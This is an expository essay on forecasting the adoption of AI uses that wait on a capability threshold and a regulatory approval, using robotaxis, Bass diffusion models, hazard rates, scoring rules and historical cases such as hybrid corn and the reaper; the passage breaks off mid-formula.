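# Forecasting AI adoption when it waits on one capability threshold and one regulatory approval

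## What does it mean for adoption to wait on a capability and an approval?

Forecasting a technology's adoption means estimating how many people or firms will use it, and by when. The usual method is to extend the curve of past use or, for a product too new to have one, to borrow the curve of a similar older product. This suits products that people can buy and use as soon as they are released. Other technologies have almost no users for years, because they cannot yet do their one job reliably enough or because the law forbids their use until a regulator approves it. Driverless cars are the familiar example. Software that diagnoses patients without a doctor would be another, as would airliners without pilots.

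### Capability, permission, deployment, adoption

In early September 2026 Tesla opened its Cybercab service, taxis with no driver and no steering wheel, in six cities in Texas and Florida. By then New Yorkers had begun to see the same cars on their streets, but with a steering wheel and a person behind it. The reason is at least partly legal, as Khalifeh reported in *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City* (2026). New York State requires a human driver to keep a hand on the wheel at all times, and the city's taxi commission does not let autonomous vehicles carry paying passengers.

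*Capability* is what a system can do, how reliably, and under what conditions. Driverless trips in Florida are good evidence of how a system drives there, but weaker evidence of how it would drive in Brooklyn in a snowstorm. Test results may also not carry over to real use. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of the cases in real hospitals. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent predictive ability came from doctors who already suspected sepsis.

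*Permission* is the legal right to offer or use a system for a given purpose in a given place. *Deployment* is the maker putting it into real use there. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use it, and *diffusion* is the spread of a technology among its possible users after launch, through many such decisions.

People tend to confuse deployment with adoption, and early figures make this easy. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began gradually admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026, after tens of thousands had signed up. Six weeks later, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Diego or Tampa could hail a car. In between, many people who had already decided to ride were waiting for Waymo to admit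 them. Ride counts from those weeks would show how fast Waymo admitted people, but very little about how many wanted to ride.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, separate the first existence of a capability from its deployment in widely used products and from its measurable effects on society. Forecasters who mix these up can disagree without noticing that they are answering different questions. The study cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Wording presumably explains part of that 69-year gap, since rephrasing a single question moved answers by ten to fifteen years, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Sarma and colleagues treat legal and regulatory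 limits as one reason among several why a capability may exist without wide use. For a taxi, a drug or an aircraft, the law matters enough to be treated separately.

### The S-curve and two kinds of forecast

Once people are free to buy a product, the number of users tends to follow an S-shaped curve. A few people try it early and others copy them. Growth speeds up because each new user gives more people someone to copy. It slows later because fewer people are left to adopt, and they are often the least interested. The classic example is a 1943 study of Iowa farmers who took up hybrid seed corn. The change took more than ten years, and most farmers at first planted the new seed on only part of their land, so counting adopters did not measure how much it was used. The *Bass model*, which Frank Bass published in 1969, is a formula for this pattern that divides buyers into those who adopt independently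 and those who imitate others. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) lists several related models, which share the Bass model's assumption that anyone who wants the product can get it.

A *trend model* forecasts adoption by extending a smooth curve of this kind, either fitted to past data or borrowed from similar technologies. A *threshold model* keeps adoption near zero until stated conditions hold, then lets it grow. Two conditions matter most here. The *capability threshold* is the level of performance, usually reliability, below which a use is not worthwhile or not allowed. The *approval gate* is the regulatory decision required before anyone may sell or use the product. The *launch date* is the first day on which the product has passed both.

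Suppose someone has to forecast driverless taxi rides in New York City for 2030. The city has had no paid driverless rides so far, so a smooth curve fitted to its history stays at zero. The forecaster could borrow the growth curve from California, where Waymo gave about 1.5 million driverless rides in September 2026 alone, according to Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. But that curve doesn't show when rides will start in New York, and the forecast depends mostly on that date.

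A threshold model splits the problem into three questions: when will the state change its law, when will the cars handle New York streets well enough, and, if both happen, how fast will ridership grow? The answer to the last is a *conditional forecast*, which estimates what follows if a stated event happens, separately from the chance that it happens. For the first, a forecaster might look for a *base rate*, meaning how often or how fast similar past cases passed the same step, such as the time other states took to go from test permits to paid driverless service. It also helps to identify the *binding condition*, the unmet condition that is holding deployment back now. In New York, that appears to be the law. If the legislature changed the law tomorrow, the binding condition might become winter driving or the supply of cars.

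The drawback of a threshold model is that the capability and the approval each need their own estimate. A forecaster who guesses badly about the legislature does no better than one who uses a bad trend curve. The model also needs a trend model for the years after launch.

### Which uses need which

AI uses differ in whether they face a demanding capability threshold and in whether they face an approval gate, which gives four groups.

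| | No approval gate | Approval gate |
|---|---|---|
| **Low or no capability threshold** | Drafting a letter with a chatbot | Marking suspicious spots on a scan for a radiologist who reads every scan anyway |
| **High capability threshold** | Handling customer refunds with no staff involved | Driving without a human, diagnosing without a doctor, flying without a pilot |

A chatbot that drafts letters needs to be only somewhat good, because the user can fix its mistakes and still save time. People with different patience start using it at different levels of quality, so adoption doesn't depend on a single quality threshold. Programming assistants spread in much the same way, with programmers checking the code before it takes effect. They reached widespread use among software developers within one to four years of release, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare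 and colleagues (2026).

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent (software that carries out tasks by itself) that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system, with nobody checking its work. Whether the failures are predictable matters as much as how often they happen. The paper's consistency measure runs each task several times, takes the share *p* of runs that succeed, and scores the task (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always gets nine tasks in ten right and always fails the tenth scores a perfect 1, because it is fully consistent. An agent that succeeds in nine runs out of ten on every task has the same 90% average but scores 0.64. A company could learn which tasks to keep away from the first agent, but the second could get any refund wrong.

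Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose quickly while overall reliability improved only a little. The result is only suggestive, because they used two benchmarks, one with just 26 customer-service tasks, and stronger models have come out since. Still, it is a reason not to infer from rising benchmark scores alone that models have passed a reliability threshold.

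The scan-marking software is the opposite case. Radiologists can benefit from it even if it makes mistakes, but in the United States the Food and Drug Administration regulates it as a medical device, regardless of what radiologists think of it. Bengio and colleagues report that medical AI that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research settings often takes another three to five years to reach widespread use. That period covers approval, fitting the software into clinical routine and training physicians, so a forecaster cannot tell from it how much of the delay is due to the regulator.

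The last group faces both conditions, and its thresholds can be far higher. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which a system with 90% reliability can't reach through small refinements.

The table sorts uses, so one technology can appear in several cells. Driving is the clearest example because engineers have standard terms for it. The international standard *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* sets its levels by the roles the design gives the human and the system, regardless of how well either performs. *Levels of Automation*, from the carmakers' association Alliance for Automotive Innovation, explains that at Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver must watch the road, and that from Level 3 upwards the system does the whole driving task while engaged.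 A car that drives very well can therefore still be Level 2 if its design requires a driver to supervise it.

New York officials draw a similar line. The city's transportation department told reporters that Tesla needed no permit because it was testing a "supervised" system, but that any company that wants to test autonomous technology must get city and state approval (Khalifeh, *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*, 2026). Waymo did need a permit for its tests in the city, although it also kept a person behind the wheel. Whether a company needs approval therefore depends on what it declares its system to be, even when the cars look alike from the street.

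### Performance by degrees, decisions by yes or no

Performance usually improves by degrees. A self-driving car might make fewer errors per thousand miles this year than last, or cope with rain it couldn't handle before. Somebody therefore has to choose the level of performance that counts as good enough. Some capabilities do improve suddenly. Bengio and colleagues describe language models that became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, and researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

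The success rate a forecaster requires can move a forecast by more than a year, even when the AI's capability is the same. In 2025 the best AI agents could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about two and a half hours, with a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, the limit was 20 to 30 minutes. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the 80% limit doubles about every seven months. On that trend, agents would need another 16 to 20 months to do at 80% what they could already do at 50%. Bengio and colleagues think even 80% is probably too low for unsupervised work in many professions.

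Removing the human from the driver's seat, by contrast, is a yes-or-no decision. Two Waymo documents describe how the company intends to get from gradual improvement to that decision. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a procedure in which engineers run a candidate version of the software through a set of simulated road situations, score each for collisions and serious injuries, add up the results and compare them with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand. The test score is one input among several. Under *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), experts judge from all the evidence whether the car would be free of unreasonable risk without the trained operator, and the company keeps the operator in place until it has established that. These are Waymo's accounts of its own procedures, and they do not prove that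 its safety threshold is right, but they show why steadily improving software can produce no driverless rides for years and then start producing them within one week.

Waymo also makes this decision many times, each time for a particular set of roads, speeds and weather. Readiness for quiet residential streets at 25 miles an hour is therefore decided separately from readiness for anything faster. As the positive decisions add up, national adoption starts to look like a smooth curve, even though service in each city began in a single step.

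### Approvals in steps

Regulators can also grant a *staged approval*, which widens the permitted use in steps as evidence accumulates. Federal regulators have approved some robotaxis without steering wheels and may let makers drop the brake pedal next, according to *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Associated Press, 2026). These federal decisions cover how a vehicle may be built, but the state and the city decide whether it may carry passengers in Manhattan. A forecaster should therefore check which regulator has approved robotaxis and what the approval covers.

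Progress towards approval can also reverse. In 2025 New York City gave Waymo a six-month test permit, which expired in March 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul reversed an earlier decision to allow a limited service outside the city. Waymo has continued to collect data there with the self-driving feature switched off.

Reaching the capability threshold and winning approval are not independent. Regulators want evidence of safe driving, and companies gather much of that evidence on public roads, where they may need permission to drive. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a feedback loop in self-driving cars, in which better technology allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data, which improved the technology. This process took over two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the one before. A forecaster who estimates the chance of reaching the threshold and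 the chance of approval separately, then multiplies them, will usually get the wrong number.

Researchers disagree about how long such delays will last. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow diffusion to remain the norm wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Sarma and colleagues warn against relying on the history of technologies like electrification, since software can reach everyone at once through the cloud and very capable AI might speed up its own deployment. Fast distribution helps a great deal in the top left corner of the table, but much less for a driverless taxi in a state that requires a hand on the wheel. Even there, AI that helped a company assemble its safety evidence could shorten the wait.

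The question is when extending a smooth trend gives misleading forecasts for uses of AI that need both a certain capability and regulatory approval, and whether a forecast built around those two conditions is more accurate. It may not be, because the dates of laws and safety decisions are hard to predict. Self-driving cars, drugs and aircraft have been through enough of these decisions that we can check forecasts about them against what happened.

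## How do trend models and threshold models produce a forecast?

Most trend forecasts for a new product start from the Bass model, which has three parameters. The *market potential*, m, is the number of people who will eventually adopt. The *coefficient of innovation*, p, is the yearly rate at which people adopt without any influence from others. The *coefficient of imitation*, q, sets how much that rate rises as more people adopt. Let F(t) be the fraction of the market potential that has adopted t years after launch. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, a survey of the model and its many extensions, give Bass's equation as

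dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

The term (1 − F) is the fraction of people who have not adopted yet, and (p + qF) is the rate at which they do so. At launch there is nobody to copy, so the rate is just p. Towards the end it approaches p + q, but few people are left. The equation has an exact solution:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)·e^(−(p+q)t))

Multiplying F by m gives the number of adopters. *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications of such models from 15 articles and found average values of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. With those values, adoption reaches 4% after one year, 15% after three, 33% after five, 55% after seven and 81% after ten. New adoptions per year peak ln(q/p)/(p + q) years after launch, which is 6.2 years with the same values.

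On this curve, adoption starts at t = 0 whenever p is above zero, so a forecaster who wants to show ten years without adoption has to set t = 0 ten years after the forecast begins.

### Borrowing the parameters

Before launch, nobody can estimate p, q or m from the product's own sales. The simplest method that Langrené and colleagues describe is to regress each year's new adopters on the running total of adopters and on its square. The constant in that regression equals pm, and the two slopes equal q − p and −q/m. For a product that cannot legally be sold yet, every figure is zero, so the constant is zero and any slopes fit equally well. The more elaborate methods need sales data too. Bayesian methods start with a guess and revise it as sales come in, so a forecast made before launch depends entirely on that guess.

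Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn write in *The Bass Model*, a technical note that accompanies their marketing textbook, that estimating the model requires at least four sales observations. They add that by the time a firm has enough data for good estimates, it has already made its critical investment decisions. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) studied twelve innovations and simulated data. They found that the estimates were biased and that they changed systematically as later years were added, because the data contained too little information for such a complex model.

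Forecasters therefore borrow p and q from older products and estimate m separately, for example from a survey of buyers' intentions. Some have forecast self-driving cars this way. The forecast depends heavily on which older products they choose. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) gives the average p and q for its own 32 household products alongside the averages from two earlier studies, and putting each pair into the formula produces very different forecasts.

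| Averages taken from | p | q | Peak year for new adoptions | Adopted after 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 consumer durables (Bass's original study) | 0.0167 | 0.33 | 8.6 | 33% |
| 213 applications (Sultan and colleagues) | 0.03 | 0.38 | 6.2 | 55% |
| 32 consumer durables (Kohli and colleagues) | 0.0076 | 0.276 | 12.7 | 14% |

These figures are rough because a curve drawn from average parameters differs from the average of the individual curves. The products in the last row that had already peaked took 19.6 years on average to do so, while the formula gives 12.7 years.

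Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, tested forecasts that borrow from the sales history of older products. They fitted a Bass curve to each of 23 electronic products launched in the United States before 1995, then used the results to forecast 21 products launched later, including digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones. They measured error as the average yearly miss divided by the product's average yearly sales. The best methods combined several older products and had errors of about 50%. Published averages for consumer electronics had errors of 69% with one set and 103% with another. Using the single most similar older product was not statistically better than using one picked at random.

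The methods made those errors despite two advantages that a forecaster working before an approval would not have. Goodwin and colleagues gave every method the market potential, which they had estimated from the later sales, and started each forecast from the year in which sales really began. The shape of the curve was not the main cause of the errors, since a Bass curve fitted to each product's own full sales record had an error of only 14%. Part of the cause was that q had risen between the two periods, which nobody in 1995 could have known.

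Forecasts that borrow from an earlier product's adoption can work. In *DIRECTV*, Frank Bass and colleagues (2001) report a 1992 forecast of satellite television subscriptions that proved quite good for 1994 to 1999. They based it on buyers' stated intentions and on the spread of cable television in the 1980s, an analogy that managers chose. This is one success over five years, and the client was planning its own launch, so it largely controlled the launch date.

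Forecasts based on older products also have what Lilien and colleagues call a *success bias*. Sales records exist mostly for products that succeeded, so a curve based on them leaves out the chance that a new product fails or, if it is awaiting approval, never launches.

Kohli and colleagues point out that work on the Bass model treats the start of sales as known and everything earlier as irrelevant. They studied that earlier period for 32 products by measuring the *incubation time*, from the last patent before launch to the first year of noticeable sales. The median was seven years, with no wait for the electric knife and 23 years for the dishwasher. Their reasons for such delays include legal requirements such as drug testing, along with money, distribution and quality that still needed improvement. Since the sample includes only successful products, it cannot show how often a long wait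 ends in failure.

### From reliability to a launch date

A threshold model adds an estimate of the launch date. Suppose that a system's reliability, measured for example in miles driven between serious failures, doubles at a steady pace. Let q₀ be today's reliability (nothing to do with Bass's q), θ the required level and D the doubling time. After t years the reliability is q₀·2^(t/D), and it reaches the requirement at the crossing date

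C = D·log₂(θ/q₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed, and D is the time each one takes. If a driverless car now goes 1,000 miles between serious failures and that distance doubles every year, it meets a requirement of 100,000 miles after 6.6 years and one of 1,000,000 miles after 10.0 years. The estimate of 16 to 20 months for software agents in the previous section comes from the same formula.

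The requirement θ and today's reliability sit inside a logarithm, so errors in them change the forecast fairly little. Setting θ at half its true value puts the forecast off by one doubling time, and a tenfold error puts it off by 3.3. Errors in the doubling time, D, matter more because D multiplies everything. If doubling takes eighteen months instead of a year, the two dates move from 6.6 to 10.0 years and from 10.0 to 14.9 years. D is also hard to measure at high reliability, because serious failures become so rare that it takes a great many miles to see whether their rate has halved.

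A threshold model still extends a smooth trend, but the trend is in reliability, which may have years of data, rather than in adoption, which has none. If reliability stops doubling at a steady rate, the predicted date for crossing the threshold will be wrong, even if the forecaster models regulatory approval carefully.

If the regulator's review starts only once the system meets the requirement, at crossing date C, and takes R years, the launch date is L = C + R. If the review runs alongside development and would end at date A, the launch date is the later of the two, L = max(C, A). When these dates are uncertain, taking the later of their averages can give too early a launch date. Suppose the crossing date is equally likely to be year 6 or year 10, and so is the approval date, independently. Each averages year 8. The launch comes in year 6 only if both are early, which has a one in four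 chance, and otherwise it comes in year 10, so the average launch date is year 9. If the two dates always matched, because the regulator waits for the same evidence that the engineers do, the average launch date would be year 8.

Often nobody knows how long a regulator will take, and all a forecaster has is a rough chance of approval per year. The usual tool is a *hazard*, h, the rate at which the event happens given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard, the probability of approval within t years is

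P = 1 − e^(−ht)

A forecaster can estimate h from a base rate by dividing the number of past approvals by the total time applicants spent waiting. If five states waited a combined 15 years and three of them approved, h is 0.2 per year. The chance of approval is then 18% within one year, 63% within five and 86% within ten. A constant hazard means that a regulator who has not approved an application after five years is as likely to approve it in the next year as it was in the first. That is plausible for a legislature that may or may not take up a bill, but less so for an agency working to a deadline, where approvals cluster around the due date. A forecaster can let h vary over time, but this requires more guesses.

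The Bass model is also a hazard model, in which p + qF is the rate at which people who have not yet adopted do so. Without imitation (q = 0), its solution is 1 − e^(−pt), the same formula as for approval. With millions of separate buyers, a value of 0.55 means that 55% of them have adopted, whereas with a single regulator it means a 55% chance that everyone is allowed to buy and a 45% chance that nobody is.

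Finally, adoption t years from now is F(t − L) once t has passed the launch date L, and zero before it. In the driverless car example, suppose the review lasts eighteen months after the crossing date and adoption follows a Bass curve with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. If the requirement is 100,000 miles, launch comes in year 8.1 and adoption in year 12 is about 22%. Raising the requirement to a million miles, with the same Bass parameters, delays launch to year 11.5 and cuts adoption in year 12 to about 2%.

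Using F(t − L) means treating adoption as following the same curve whenever the launch happens, which may not be true in reality. Among the products that Kohli and colleagues studied, longer incubation went with a lower p (a correlation of −0.41) and a longer climb to peak sales (0.68). Whatever had delayed a product, such as complexity or the need for other equipment, often kept slowing its adoption after launch. A purely legal delay might instead leave buyers waiting, as the sign-up lists for Waymo's new cities suggest. A forecaster has to decide which kind of delay is the closer match before borrowing a curve.

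### Two futures and their average

Suppose a forecaster thinks launch is equally likely in year 5 or year 15, perhaps because a law will pass either in this round of legislation or in the next, a decade later. With the same Bass curve, adoption looks like this.

| Year | Launch in year 5 | Launch in year 15 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 15% | 0% | 8% |
| 10 | 33% | 0% | 17% |
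| 12 | 55% | 0% | 27% |
| 15 | 81% | 0% | 41% |
| 20 | 97% | 33% | 65% |

In year 12, adoption is either about 55% or zero. The average, 27%, matches neither outcome. Anyone who built charging stations for 27% adoption would have about half as many as they needed, or would need none of them.

The average column still looks much like an ordinary adoption curve, only slower, and it becomes smoother as the number of possible launch dates grows. If launch is equally likely at any moment between year 5 and year 15, average adoption is 7% in year 10, 15% in year 12, 36% in year 15 and 75% in year 20, with no visible jump. Adoption starts sharply in each possible future, but at different times, so averaging spreads the starts out. A forecaster who sees only the average, for instance because a panel of experts has combined its answers into one line, can easily mistake it for a trend.

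A total across many places is smooth for a similar reason, but in that case actual adoption is smooth too. Suppose there are 50 equally large states, and each launches in year 5 or year 15 depending on its own coin toss. In year 12, adoption in each state is either 55% or zero. National adoption is close to 27%, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, compared with 27 points for a single state. The smooth forecast is a good one here because the states decide independently. If a federal rule or one well-publicised crash can push them all the same way, so that the correlation between any two states is 0.5, the national standard deviation is about 20 points, and adding more states hardly reduces it.

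### How to score the two forecasts

Forecasters can be compared fairly only with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives them their best expected score when they report what they believe. For yes-or-no questions, the usual rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Suppose the question is whether anyone will be using the product in year 12. A smooth adoption curve that passes through 27% that year implies a yes with near certainty, which scores about 0 if the product launched early and about 1 if it did not. If the two launch dates are equally likely, the smooth forecast averages about 0.5, while a forecaster who says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

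For a quantity such as the adoption rate, the *continuous ranked probability score* serves the same purpose. It takes the average distance between the forecast's possible values and the outcome, then subtracts half the average distance between two values drawn at random from the forecast. The subtraction reduces the penalty for expressing uncertainty. If the forecast is a single number, the score is the distance between that number and the outcome. Here are the scores for year 12, in percentage points, where lower is again better.

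| Forecast for year 12 | If launch was in year 5 | If launch is in year 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 27% | 27 | 27 |
| Anywhere from 17% to 37%, all equally likely | 24 | 24 |
| Anywhere from 0% to 55%, all equally likely | 18 | 18 |
| Even chances of 0% and 55% | 14 | 14 |
| 10% chance of 0%, 90% chance of 55% | 1 | 44 |

The two-peaked forecast with even chances gets half the penalty of the single number, and it also beats the broad smooth range. But the two-peaked forecast in the last row, which was wrongly almost certain of an early launch, does much worse than a forecast of 27%. A threshold model is therefore worth having only if its user can put sensible probabilities on the launch dates.

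If a tournament or client also wants a single number and scores it by squared error, the best answer is the average, 27%, even from a forecaster who is certain that adoption won't be anywhere near it. Many published adoption forecasts are single lines on a chart, and readers usually can't tell whether the line is a path the forecaster expects or an average of paths that look nothing like it.

### Thresholds that differ between users

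The thresholds discussed so far, such as a law, are the same for everyone, but economic thresholds differ from buyer to buyer. These differences can produce a smooth adoption curve without a regulator or imitation among buyers. The best-known example is the mechanical reaper. Obed Hussey patented one in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick followed in 1834, but American farmers did not start buying them in large numbers until the mid-1850s. The traditional explanation, as the Richmond Fed recounts, was that the Crimean War limited Russian grain exports and raised the price of wheat. In the 1960s the Stanford economist Paul David proposed instead that most farms had been too small for a reaper to be worth buying.

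A reaper cost about the same each year on any size of farm, but the wages it saved grew with acreage. It paid for itself only above a threshold acreage, equal to its yearly cost divided by the wages saved per acre. If wages rose by a quarter and the price of reapers stayed the same, the threshold fell by a fifth. That is roughly what happened in the Midwest, where demand for workers pushed wages up relative to the price of reapers while farms were getting larger. By David's figures, average wheat acreage was 21 acres below the threshold in 1849 to 1853 and only 5 acres below it in the next four years. Each farmer either adopted the reaper or didn't, but because farms varied in size, total adoption rose gradually as the threshold fell below the acreage of more farms.

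Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, examined records of who bought early reapers and found surprisingly many small farmers among them. Neighbours shared machines, and local markets developed where farmers could pay others to reap for them. A farm with too little wheat to justify a whole reaper could still buy one and sell the machine's time to others. David's calculation also treated the reaper as hardly changing over those twenty years, so any delay due to poor early machines would have looked like a delay due to farm size. These criticisms weaken the claim that a threshold on each farm's size explains the timing, though costs may still have mattered in some other way. The lesson for forecasting is that users can get round an economic threshold much more easily than a law that forbids the use to everyone.

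*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) applies the idea to AI systems whose quality is uneven. In the model, tasks lie along a line, and an AI system knows the right answer at scattered points. Between those points it guesses, and its errors grow with the width of the gap. Gans compares the tool to a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre spans, which are safe, and 8-metre spans, which are not. The average span is 5 metres, but a person walking across spends four-fifths of the distance on the long spans, so the average span under their feet is 6.8 metres. Someone who will tolerate 6 metres is right to stay off the bridge, even though the 5-metre average is within their limit.

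Gans calls a user *blind* if they cannot tell which tasks the tool handles well, so they must use it for everything or nothing. Let R be the average error the user can tolerate divided by the average error they will encounter. A blind user adopts the tool only if R is at least 1, and then gets a value of 1 − 1/R, on a scale where a flawless tool is worth 1. Usage stays at zero while R is below 1, even if reliability triples from R = 0.3 to R = 0.9.

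If users can see where the tool is reliable, they use it only there, and it has some value to them at every level of R. Working out Gans's formula at R = 1 shows that these users already get about a third of the value of a flawless tool, while users who cannot see where it is reliable gain nothing. Gradual growth then replaces the threshold. Waymo's practice of approving separate sets of roads, speeds and weather is arguably a version of this, except that the company does the sorting for passengers. Gans offers no data, and the model places tasks on a single line to keep the mathematics manageable. The result is still a good reason for forecasters to check whether users or makers can pick out the safe cases before assuming a capability threshold.

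A further complication is that firms can wait on purpose. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy an AI system now, run a limited pilot, or wait. Deployment has a cost that the firm cannot recover, and a system installed today captures only part of later improvements. Waiting keeps the choice open, and so does a pilot, which costs less than deployment and lets the firm learn something. This is a *real-options* model, meaning that it treats the right to invest later as an asset that the firm gives up when it commits.

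In one of Tewari's numerical cases, the firm expects the technology to be 1.8 times as good next period, and an installed system would capture a fifth of the gain. Piloting is then worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and full deployment −0.098. If the expected improvement rises to 2.4 times, the pilot is worth 0.726 and full deployment 0.016. Faster expected progress makes both options more valuable but widens the pilot's lead over full deployment. If the installed system could capture most of the gain, immediate full deployment would be the best choice in both cases.

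Uncertainty also raises the value a project must reach before a firm should invest. In a continuous-time version of the model, using Tewari's illustrative interest and growth rates, a firm should wait until the project is worth about 1.9 times its cost when the technology's value fluctuates by 20% a year, and about 2.9 times when it fluctuates by 40%. Tewari, who works at an investment firm that backs AI companies, chose the numbers to show the different outcomes clearly, so they don't measure how large the effect is in practice. If firms wait in this way, the number of pilots can grow for years with almost no full deployment, so extending the curve of pilots would not forecast full deployment. Firms may also hold back after an approval for reasons of their own, so the launch date is only the earliest point at which adoption can start.

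### Can a threshold model be wrong?

The main objection to threshold models is that they have too many free parameters. The Bass model needs p, q and m. A threshold model needs all three, plus today's reliability, the doubling time, the requirement and at least one number for the regulator. With that many parameters, a forecaster can fit any history, including twenty years without adoption, and can explain away any missed date by saying that the regulator quietly raised the requirement, progress slowed, or some unforeseen condition turned out to matter. A sceptic could fairly say that "adoption will take off once the conditions are met" is compatible with every possible future.

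There is evidence that extra parameters make adoption forecasts less accurate. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* (Bemmaor and Lee, 2002) compared the Bass model with a more flexible one that contains it as a special case. The flexible model lost accuracy faster as the forecasts reached further ahead. Both models had sales data to constrain their parameters, but a forecast made before launch has none.

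The trend model has the same weakness, though it is less visible. Its launch date is also a free parameter, so forecasters who miss can shift the whole curve later and keep its shape. A stronger reply is that the conditions in a threshold model can be dated and scored one at a time, long before anyone adopts anything. If the car with 1,000 miles between serious failures doubles its reliability every year, it should reach 8,000 miles after three years. If it reaches only 2,000, the doubling time has been three years instead of one, and at that pace the car will meet the 100,000-mile requirement about 20 years after the start, not 6.6. The forecaster learns this in year 3, when the error would not yet show in user numbers because adoption would be zero either way.

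The same goes for the regulator. The statement "The state will allow paid driverless rides by the end of 2028" will be clearly true or false on a known day. If it is false, someone who gave it 80% gets a Brier score of 0.64, against 0.25 for someone who gave it 50%. Tewari suggests that firms similarly state in advance what observable result would turn a pilot into a deployment and what result would end it.

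This method works only if the forecaster writes down the conditions, measures and probabilities beforehand, and counts it as a miss if an unlisted condition caused the delay. Even then, θ may be the forecaster's guess until approval, and perhaps afterwards too, because regulators often don't publish the level of reliability they require. One decision by one regulator also gives very little evidence about whether a hazard of 0.2 was a good estimate, since approval in year 2 and approval in year 9 are both quite compatible with it. To judge the method, forecasters need many decisions of the same kind, made by regulators who recorded when each application arrived and what happened to it.

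## How reliable are smooth trends where no approval is needed?

Economists have tested trend models far more often than threshold models, and trend models do well on suitable products. The standard example is hybrid corn, which Iowa farmers could plant without anyone's permission and took more than ten years to adopt.

### Hybrid corn, district by district

Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in each state and in smaller areas called crop reporting districts. The logistic curve is the Bass model with imitators only (p = 0). Griliches described each curve by its origin (when the change began), slope (how fast it went) and ceiling (where it stopped). Across 132 districts, the median curve accounted for 98% of the variation in the data.

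*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) explains why adoption curves were steeper in some regions than in others. A region with a slope of 1 went from 12% to 88% hybrid seed in four years, while a region with a slope of 0.5 took eight. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, so farmers gained the most bushels per acre where yields were already high, and they switched fastest there.

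The origins depended instead on when good seed reached each area. A hybrid bred for Iowa's growing season did badly further south, so breeders had to develop new seed for other areas. Griliches dated the arrival of good seed by the year hybrids reached 10% of an area's acreage, which was 1936 in parts of Iowa and after 1948 in parts of Alabama. These dates closely matched the years when hybrids first clearly outyielded ordinary corn in local trials (rank correlation 0.93). Seed companies went first to the areas with the most corn, and market density predicted the order of entry well (rank correlation 0.7). Leaving out the Southeast, where public research stations had started late and private seed companies had met obstacles, raised the correlation to 0.9.

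Even this classic study of smooth diffusion needed something like a launch date for each district, and the launch dates had different causes from the growth that followed. A forecaster who applied Iowa's curve to Alabama in the mid-1930s would have predicted adoption about twelve years too early and also gotten its speed wrong.

Differing ceilings on adoption also made forecasting difficult. By 1959 nearly all the corn in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid, but adoption had levelled off at 30 to 60% in dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota. Griliches warned that better seed or better corn prices could raise a ceiling. Years later, he was not entirely happy with a curve in which adoption depended only on time, and recalled having tried an alternative in which rising profitability drove it.

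### Fifty-three falling costs

Griliches fitted each curve to existing data by adjusting three parameters, so the close fit does not show that such curves forecast well. A fairer test is a *hindcast*, in which the forecaster uses only the data available at some past date and compares the forecast with what followed.

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested a very simple rule for forecasting technology costs. Farmer and Lafond collected the yearly costs of 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. The rule assumed that the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost over the previous five years would continue from the latest value. Applying it at every possible starting year, up to 20 years ahead, gave 6,391 forecasts.

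In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. If τ is the number of years ahead, m the number of past changes used, and the error is measured in units of the typical yearly shock, the expected squared error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

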